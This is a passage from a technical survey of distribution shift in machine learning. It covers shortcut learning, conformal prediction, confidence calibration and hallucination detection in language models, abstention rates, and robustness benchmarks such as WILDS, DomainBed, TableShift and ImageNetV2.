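A classifier adds up the evidence for each label. A picture of an empty lake shows no bill or feet, so the bird features favour neither label, but the water still counts as evidence for "waterbird". When Ming and colleagues tested their networks on scenes without birds, the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

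They also proved that this can happen at any level of confidence. In their simplified model with two equally common classes, the probability of "waterbird" for a picture without a bird is

1 / (1 + exp(−2βs))

where s is the strength of the background signal and β is a positive constant that reflects how much the classifier relies on it. If 2β is 1, a signal of 3 gives 95% confidence and a signal of 5 gives 99.3%. A classifier that used only the bird would give 50%. The most confident mistakes therefore occur where the shortcut is strongest, and a confidence threshold accepts exactly those inputs. The proof covers classifiers that are optimal in every training environment, provided there are no more environments than unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues had shown that invariant risk minimization fails under the same condition.

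Classifiers can also be confident about unusual inputs without a planted shortcut. In *Trust Issues* (2020), Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours. The records covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. The researchers left one kind of patient out of training, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, then checked whether the models were less certain about those patients.

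The models reliably flagged only newborns, who differed most from the other patients. Dropout, variational inference and ensembles all failed to flag the other groups reliably. For emergency admissions in Boston, detection was barely as good as guessing. The models also predicted death less well for these patients, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on patients in general.

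Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one measurement by factors of 10 to 10,000, as a data-entry error might, and most of the models became more certain. A classifier divides inputs into regions that extend indefinitely, and its confidence tends to grow with distance from the boundary. Suppose a model computes x − 2 and turns the result into a probability. At x = 5 it is 95% confident, and at x = 50 it is almost 100% confident, even if no patient has ever had a value above 10. Ensemble members have slightly different boundaries, so they disagree near the boundaries but usually agree far away.

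Simple models of the inputs alone detected these corrupted values, though they missed most of the unusual patient groups. They were also best at distinguishing the Boston records from the national ones. Yet models trained on either set predicted deaths well in the other, so unfamiliar inputs did not always lead to wrong predictions, and rejecting every patient from the new source would have been unnecessary.

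### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. This is how its simplest form would give an animal classifier 90% coverage:

1. Train the classifier, then take 99 labelled pictures that it has not seen.
2. Give each picture a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.
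3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new picture, include every label with a score of at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives a new picture a 60% chance of being a coyote, 25% a dog, 10% a bobcat and 5% a fox, the prediction set is "coyote or dog".

The guarantee requires the 99 pictures and the new one to be exchangeable, which means every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new picture's score then has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument doesn't require an accurate classifier, although a poor one produces larger sets.

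The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs, so it can fall when the mix of inputs changes. For example, if the sets miss the right animal more often at night, coverage falls when the classifier moves from sites where 80% of pictures are taken in the daytime to sites where 20% are.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured such a loss of coverage on 1,503 records of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, prediction intervals designed for 90% coverage contained the true noise level 90.2% of the time. When the researchers resampled the test records to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%.

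Their correction weights each calibration score by how common its input is under the new conditions relative to the old ones. In the animal example, daytime pictures get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and night pictures 0.8/0.2 = 4. With 80 daytime and 20 night pictures for calibration, the night pictures carry 80% of the total weight. The method then adds the new picture's weight, treating its score as infinite, and sets the threshold at the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. If an input is so unusual that its weight exceeds 10% of the total, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label.

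With the correct weights, coverage on the shifted noise records returned to 90.8%, but it varied more between trials because weighting reduces the effective sample size. A standard formula for that size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 10,000/325, or about 31, for the 100 animal pictures.

The correction assumes covariate shift, so P(Y|X) must stay the same, and the calibration data must include every kind of input found in the new conditions. It also needs the right weights. Tibshirani and colleagues reached 91.0% coverage with weights they estimated by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires unlabeled data from the new conditions. But their data had only five input variables, and one of the two classifiers they tried had exactly the same form as the shift they had created. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that these weights must be known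 or well approximated even when the inputs have many dimensions, as photographs do. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a related method for label shift.

### Adjusting the sets as conditions drift

A forecaster who soon learns the right answers can correct the sets without knowing what has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed updating the target error rate after every prediction:

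αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the desired error rate, αₜ is the rate used to build the set at step t, and errₜ is 1 if that set missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine successes, so the adjustments balance when the sets miss 10% of the time.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. If αₜ falls below zero, the method returns every possible answer and can't miss, so αₜ can never drift far from the range between 0 and 1. It follows that after T predictions, the overall error rate differs from α by at most

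(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With the settings above and α₁ = 0.1, this is 181/T. The error rate could still be as high as 28% after 1,000 predictions and about 12% after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, using a simplified version of *The Washington Post*'s election-night forecasts. They ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone, from east to west. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell well below 90% when the results moved into a new time zone, while that of the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90%. The adaptive method also maintained its coverage when predicting Fannie Mae's share-price volatility through the 2008 financial crisis.

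The method needs the true answer after each prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed answers as an open problem. A hospital, for example, may wait months to confirm a diagnosis. The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary conformal prediction's because, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, it applies only to average coverage over the whole stream. A method that returned every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time would satisfy a 90% guarantee. Coverage at any given time depends on how fast conditions change and on the choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing their volatility errors by the predicted volatility, coverage fluctuated much more.

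### Whether a language model's confidence carries over

Researchers can ask a large language model to state its confidence, or estimate that confidence from the probabilities of the words it produces or from its internal activations. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state the chance that they would answer a question correctly, then answer it, then state the chance that their answer was right. The questions included English trivia, the same trivia translated into Marathi, an Indian language, and 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local events, based on Marathi news reports. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

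| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local Marathi facts | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4 and a moderate difference to Claude. Both did much worse on questions about local facts. The confidence they stated before answering barely predicted which local questions they would get right, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56. Kale warns that locality may not explain the whole gap, because the question sets differ in other ways. For example, native speakers graded the local answers by hand and gave partial credit, while the trivia had fixed reference answers.

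Answering first didn't always improve calibration. On logic puzzles, Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.341 before answering to 0.472 afterwards, so working through a puzzle may have made it more confident without making it more accurate.

Several groups have trained models or add-on estimators to give more reliable confidence estimates, then tested them on unfamiliar topics. *CALIBER* (2026) trained on mathematics and improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but clear errors remained. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence estimator on mathematics and found that its advantage over other methods was larger on factual questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a method trained on one trivia collection and tested on another had an average calibration error of 0.067, against 0.085 for a model with standard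 preference training. Label smoothing, an older technique that trains a model to be slightly less certain of its answers, had errors as high as 1.0, the worst possible.

A method that does well on familiar questions may not be the best one for other questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared two versions of a method that learns from whether a model's repeated answers agree. The version that used word probabilities had a low ECE on familiar data, but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. The other version lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language changed.

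*Shared Doubt* (2026) found that confidence estimators transferred best between closely related languages with the same script. Calibration held up best where the model was about equally accurate in both languages, which suggests that much of the loss of calibration comes from a change in the model's accuracy.

Changes in wording have smaller effects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how robust models' stated confidence is to rewording. The average score was 0.986 for rewording the request for an answer and 0.913 for rewording the request for a confidence level. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable.

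### Detecting made-up answers

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Many detectors are classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, and they can learn shortcuts. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, a leading detector, on a benchmark of answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into text. For one Llama 2 model, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text responses but in about half of the responses on the other two tasks.

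ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole benchmark, but only 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 within its three tasks. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else scored 0.71. Much of the detector's apparent skill could therefore come from recognizing the task. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on this benchmark and tested them on a different question-answering collection, most AUROCs were close to 0.5.

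Other results are better. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.66 for its detector on unseen datasets. *HACK* (2025) found a loss of less than 5% when detectors moved between prompt styles, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that detectors trained on one model's output also worked on other models' output. A new prompt style or a new model may be a milder shift than a new dataset. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.894 for its detector when all tasks are pooled and 0.859 when averaged over separate tasks, so differences between tasks explain only a small part of its performance. The test covers only English.

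Shortcuts in the language model itself are harder to deal with. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on their biographies. As they strengthened the correlation between surnames and attributes, every type of detector they tried became much less accurate, including those based on word probabilities and internal activations.

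The reason is similar to the one for the empty lake. Suppose 90% of the people with a certain surname were born in Moscow. A model asked where a stranger with that surname was born will probably answer "Moscow" with high confidence, and will repeat it if asked ten times. It will give the same answer with the same confidence for the one stranger in ten who was born elsewhere. Its confidence may be well calibrated on average, but no confidence threshold can separate the wrong answer from the right ones.

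Wang and colleagues also trained the models to say "I don't know" about people missing from their training data. With stronger correlations, the models refused less often when asked about other unknown people, and they recalled fewer facts about the people they had learned about. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

The researchers looked for the same effect in full-size models by asking factual questions and measuring how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently when overlap was high. That alone could reflect real knowledge, since related things do appear together. Stronger evidence comes from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, two open models whose internals the researchers could examine. Most detectors were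 barely better than chance on the answers with the highest overlap.

### Guessing, abstaining and asking for help

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of abstaining. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, which includes abstentions. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second in accuracy on the same test. In late October, the rates were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and a rate of 4% means about two.

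These figures measure abstention but not robustness to shift, because the test doesn't compare familiar conditions with unfamiliar ones. A model that rarely guesses on this test might still guess often when asked about local news in Marathi.

Some AI safety researchers propose making caution the default in unfamiliar situations. They argue that training can't cover every situation and that people can't supervise every decision, so a system should learn to recognize when it is uncertain and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action. A classifier can simply give no answer, but a safe fallback is harder to define for a moving machine, since stopping suddenly may be more dangerous than continuing.

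The proposal also depends on detecting unfamiliar situations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar, and a detector performs as Ming and colleagues' detector did on land and water scenes with the strongest shortcut. It would flag only 26 of the unfamiliar pictures for a person to review, and the other 74 would go through unchecked. It would also flag 5% of the 9,900 familiar pictures, or 495. A reviewer who gets 19 needless flags for every useful one may well stop checking them carefully.

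## Benchmarks built from shifts that occur in the field

To test a model on naturally occurring shifts, researchers collect data from many real environments and record where each example came from. They then train on some environments and test on others. If they instead pooled photographs from 300 cameras and drew the test set at random, nearly every test photograph would come from a camera that also supplied training photographs, and the score would not measure how well the model performs at new sites.

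### Ten datasets from hospitals, cameras and satellites

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten such datasets, assembled with specialists in each field. Some test a model in environments that were absent from training, such as a new hospital. Others test it on groups that were all present in training, and score it on the group where it does worst. Some datasets combine the two. The table gives the scores of models trained in the standard way (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) on four of the ten.

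| Dataset | Task | What changes in the test | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the species in a camera-trap photo | New camera sites | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in lymph-node tissue | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | Later years, worst world region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

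The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for iWildCam, where each of 182 species counts equally, however rare. The Camelyon17 result is unstable. When Koh and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

A model may score lower in a new environment because it doesn't suit that environment, or because the task is harder there for any model. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed plants are harder to count. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of data that included the test environments, then scored both models on those environments. The FMoW figures come from such a comparison, so the drop isn't just due to harder satellite images. The Camelyon17 figures come from different hospitals, so part of that drop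 could be due to harder slides.

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which the shift caused a large drop in accuracy. They left out other shifts they had examined that caused no appreciable drop, including restaurant and shop reviews by new Yelp users and road scenes from new places. WILDS therefore shows how much a real shift can reduce accuracy, but not how often real shifts do harm.

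### A test set collected twice

Two datasets can differ even when their makers try to make them the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to build the ImageNet test set. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers again looked at grids of 48 photographs and marked those that showed a given object. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the resulting 10,000 photographs, called ImageNetV2, than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

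With so many photographs, chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. If years of tuning models to the original test set had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

They tested this using the selection frequency, the share of workers who marked a photograph as showing the object. From the same pool of candidates, they built three test sets:

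| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differed by 14 points across the three sets, although all three had correct labels. But the matched set should have been about as easy as the original, which had an average frequency of 0.71.

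Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the discrepancy to noise in the selection frequencies, which came from as few as ten workers per photograph. They compared the problem to matching coins from two piles, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If we toss every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads only half the time in later tosses. Similarly, the unfiltered Flickr pool contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so a Flickr photograph's high measured frequency was more likely to be due to luck.

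In a simplified model of the process, the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the distribution of the unfiltered pool. The intended distribution's share is n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per photograph and α and β describe the pool. If α and β are both 2, this share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop is therefore not evidence that models fail on new photographs of equal difficulty, although models do lose accuracy on photographs that people find slightly less clear.

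### Ordinary training against specialized methods

Koh and colleagues also tried three methods designed for shift: invariant risk minimization (IRM), Group DRO, and CORAL, which pushes a network's features towards the same averages and correlations in every environment. At the new hospital in Camelyon17, ERM scored 70.3% and the three methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%. The only clear success was on CivilComments, where Group DRO raised the worst group's score from 56.0% to 70.0%. The training data for CivilComments, like those for Waterbirds, contain every group in the test, so Group DRO can give more weight to the rare ones. It can't do this for the new hospital in Camelyon17 because the training data include no examples from there.

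Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ERM with eight specialized methods in a larger study, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their comparison, called DomainBed, covered seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST and the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. They tested on each environment in turn, trying 20 random settings for every method and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

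They chose among the settings in three ways. The first used validation images from the training environments. The second left out one training environment at a time and measured accuracy on it. The third used images from the test environment, which a real user wouldn't have. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Source of validation images | ERM, all datasets | Best specialized method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
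|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A left-out training environment | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialized method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They add that the older methods might also improve with these changes, so the result mainly shows the risk of comparing new methods with weak baselines.

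Model selection determines the outcome of such comparisons because most specialized methods have a setting that controls how strongly they suppress unstable features. Suppose one run on Colored MNIST learns to use colour and another learns to use shape. Colour still predicts the label in validation images from the two original training environments, so the colour run is more accurate there. The researcher keeps it, and it then fails in the test. IRM can find the better rule, as its 70.2% result shows, but selecting runs on these validation images would discard it.

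The effect is also large on real photographs. With the camera-trap pictures, choosing ERM's settings on the test site instead of the training sites raised its accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%. That 5.5-point gain is larger than the 3.2-point gap between the best and worst of the nine methods when all used validation images from the training sites. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test site and the baseline on the training sites could report a sizable improvement that came entirely from the difference in tuning.

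Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues choose settings on a third group of environments, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test set. This is easy with hundreds of cameras, but with five hospitals it leaves only three for training.

Some of DomainBed's tasks are also unlike any that arise in the field. In one, a model must recognize cartoons after training on other kinds of images, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who needed such a model would collect some cartoons to train it on.

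### Shifts in tables

Banks, hospitals and governments often use models that predict from tables rather than images. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that research on shift has largely neglected these models. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with real shifts, again choosing tasks where accuracy drops. Their reference models were tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The drop in accuracy ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region of the United States, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

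Of the 19 methods compared, including the reference models, none consistently beat the tree ensembles. Methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data by doing worse on familiar data. If a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 78% on familiar data and stays at 75% on unfamiliar data, the gap shrinks from ten points to three, but the model is no better on unfamiliar data.

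The gap tended to be larger where label frequencies changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Part of the reason may be that a change in label frequencies can lower accuracy by itself. If 80% of borrowers repay in one group and 60% in another, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 20 points less accurate in the second group, even though it hasn't learned anything false about individual borrowers.

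*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight tabular datasets to find which kind of shift causes performance losses. Shifts in P(Y|X) were the most common, although most research addresses shifts in P(X).

Changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X) call for different remedies. Suppose a model that predicts who earns above a certain amount is wrong about 10% of graduates and 20% of other workers. Half the workers in the old state are graduates, but only a fifth are in the new one, so the change in P(X) alone would raise the error from 15% to 18%. If the measured error in the new state is 28%, the other ten points probably reflect a change in P(Y|X), meaning that people with the same recorded facts have different incomes in the two states.

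For the first three points, the model's makers can give more weight to workers without degrees or collect more examples of them in the old state. Neither step helps with the other ten, because the old labels are wrong for the new state. Those ten points require labelled examples from the new state or a variable that explains the difference.

One such variable might be how well each person speaks the local language. If the table leaves it out and many more people in the new state speak the language poorly, workers with the same recorded facts may earn less there on average. Adding the variable would turn much of this shift in P(Y|X) into a shift in P(X). Finding the right variable requires knowledge of the place, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y\|X-Shifts* (2024) warns that the original data may provide little insight into the new conditions.

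Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between accuracy loss and their own measure of change in P(Y|X). The two findings may be compatible, because a change in label frequency usually changes P(Y|X) too, as in the pneumonia example, so the same loss can be attributed to either change. The two studies agree about robust methods, which did no better than ordinary ones in the tests of Wang, Liu and colleagues. In those tests, the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the range of shifts that a robust method guarded against.

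### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Given a labelled table and some new rows, it predicts the labels of the new rows without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks: loan repayment, voting, and lead in children's blood. Two of the nine needed too much memory for the voting data.

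The reported losses under shift ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 in AUROC. Models that scored higher on unfamiliar data generally also scored higher on familiar data, and their losses were no smaller. Loza and colleagues describe one group of models as pretrained on real tables. This group had the best scores under shift but also the largest average loss, 0.019, compared with 0.012 for the group pretrained on synthetic tables. However, the grouping is doubtful because they also describe TabFM, which is in the real-table group, as trained on synthetic tables.

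These losses look small next to those in TableShift, where the best tree ensemble lost 22.6 points of accuracy on loan repayment. Much of the difference may come from measuring AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC depends only on whether the model ranks borrowers who repay above those who don't, so a change in the share who repay needn't affect it. The loan comparison is also imprecise, because with only 278 familiar test rows, an AUROC of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

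Average scores can also hide differences between groups of people. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested one foundation model, TabPFN, on data from three US states. Testing it in a different state lowered average accuracy only from 79.6% to 78.2%, but accuracy for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy, was 66.8% even within the same state. Light retraining aimed at the worst group raised its accuracy in a new state from 64.2% to 68.3% on average, but lowered it by 5.4 points for one of the three pairs of states. A second version raised the worst group's accuracy for all three pairs, to an average of 76.9%.

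### Robots in changed surroundings

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a broad recent test of robots, though it runs in simulation and its designers chose the shifts. It covers 17 policies, the programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each policy attempted eight household tasks under ordinary conditions, with 22 kinds of change made before the task began (such as a moved object or camera), and with 20 kinds made during the task. The table gives the success rates of five policies.

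| Policy | Ordinary conditions | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Every policy lost at least 25 points when conditions changed before the task began, and the average loss from changes during the task was 26.5 points. FastWAM did better than π0.5 under ordinary conditions but worse under both kinds of change. Two policies designed for robustness lost 33 and 35 points to changes before the task, about as much as the others.

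The averages combine very different weaknesses. Most policies handled reworded instructions well, but one change to how the robot carried out its commands left 15 of the 17 with success rates of 5% or less. Some failures resemble shortcut learning, since a policy could apparently succeed in the original tasks by repeating a familiar movement. Policies still made the grasping movement when the experimenters removed the target object, and their movements hardly changed when meaningless text replaced the instruction.

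### One held-out hospital

A medical record reflects a hospital's habits as well as the patient's condition, since doctors decide which tests to order and how to write up the results. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) tried to remove these habits from a network's internal representation. They trained the network to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and sudden deterioration. They also trained a second network to identify the hospital from the representation, and penalized the first network when the second succeeded. They added another penalty similar to IRM's.

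After training on three hospitals, the method reached an AUROC of 0.842 on a fourth, compared with 0.819 for ordinary training. Its expected calibration error there was also lower, at 0.039 compared with 0.055. At the three training hospitals, the two methods performed about equally well. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the new representation 39.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the ordinary one, so the method removed much of the hospital information it targeted.

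The gain is larger than most in DomainBed, where similar penalties did not help on average, but it comes from a single test hospital. If two methods were equally good across hospitals, the new one would still come out ahead at about half of them. More patients from the fourth hospital would make the measurement there more precise but would not add evidence about other hospitals. Testing on each of the four hospitals in turn would be a stronger check, since a method with no real advantage would win all four only about one time in 16 if the results were independent. Zhang and Li also report no margins of error for these scores and give no rule for choosing the strength of the two penalties, a kind of choice that determined the Colored MNIST results.

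Like other invariance methods, this one assumes that a hospital's practices affect the record but not the outcome. That assumption is hard to accept for readmission, which depends partly on how early a hospital sends patients home.

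## Comparisons across many models: does higher ordinary accuracy bring robustness?

Besides comparing training methods, researchers have tested hundreds or thousands of models at once to see whether those that do best on familiar data also do best on unfamiliar data. If so, a developer could pick the model with the best ordinary test score.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks. For each kind of shift, they followed three steps:

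1. Train many models on the same data, varying their design, size, settings and length of training.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an in-distribution (ID) test set and an out-of-distribution (OOD) one.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line.

They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so on an ordinary scale the points would bend near the top. On the probit scale, going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers the same distance as going from 50% to 61%.

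The points often fell almost exactly on a line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar pictures | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
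| Camera traps (iWildCam), pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines lie below the diagonal, so nearly every model loses accuracy. The good fit means that this loss is predictable, not that the models are robust. Training on more of the same data, or for longer, moved models up the line without lifting them above it. The Ben-David bound doesn't predict this pattern, because it only limits how far OOD accuracy can fall and allows any value within that limit.

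Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. For CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary random noise, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the pictures.

They showed how a line can arise in a simple mathematical model. Two equally common classes have their centres at opposite points, and the inputs of each class spread equally in all directions around its centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ. It also moves the centres by equal and opposite amounts in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained on the original data,

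probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy)

The error in this formula shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. A linear classifier's output depends on its input along only one direction, and in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to that one, so the random movement hardly matters. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

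The result depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifier learned. This condition fails when a shift reverses a shortcut, because the shift changes the feature that the models rely on.

If the linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy holds for the shifts that matter, the most accurate model on familiar data is also the most accurate on unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues stated this conditionally and answered "No" when asking whether researchers should work only on ID accuracy. Florian Wenzel and colleagues went further in 2022, advising that for robustness "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error".

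### Measuring robustness above the line

A more accurate model usually does better under shift too, so a higher OOD score doesn't show that a method made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy

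Suppose one model scores 80% on familiar data and 75% on unfamiliar data, and another scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 69% on unfamiliar data for the first and 81% for the second, their effective robustness is +6 and −5 points, respectively. The second model is slightly more accurate on the unfamiliar data, but less accurate than its ordinary score predicts.

A method can raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Suppose a ten-class model scores 90% ID and 80% OOD, exactly on a line with a slope of 1 on the probit scale. If it answers half the questions at random, its scores fall to 50% and 45%. At 50% ID accuracy, the line predicts only 33% OOD accuracy, so the model's effective robustness has risen from 0 to 12 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes, which here is −35 points. A useful method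 should raise both measures.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to increase robustness. Few of these techniques gave any effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, on unaltered photographs from new sources. Robustness to artificial changes such as blur and noise was at best a weak predictor of robustness on such photographs. Some models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had 6.7 points of effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, but their accuracy on those frames was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without the training.

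The main exception was training on larger and more varied image collections, but the gains were small. On new photographs, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Size alone wasn't enough, since one network trained on 300 million pictures scored −0.23.

### Why CLIP was more robust

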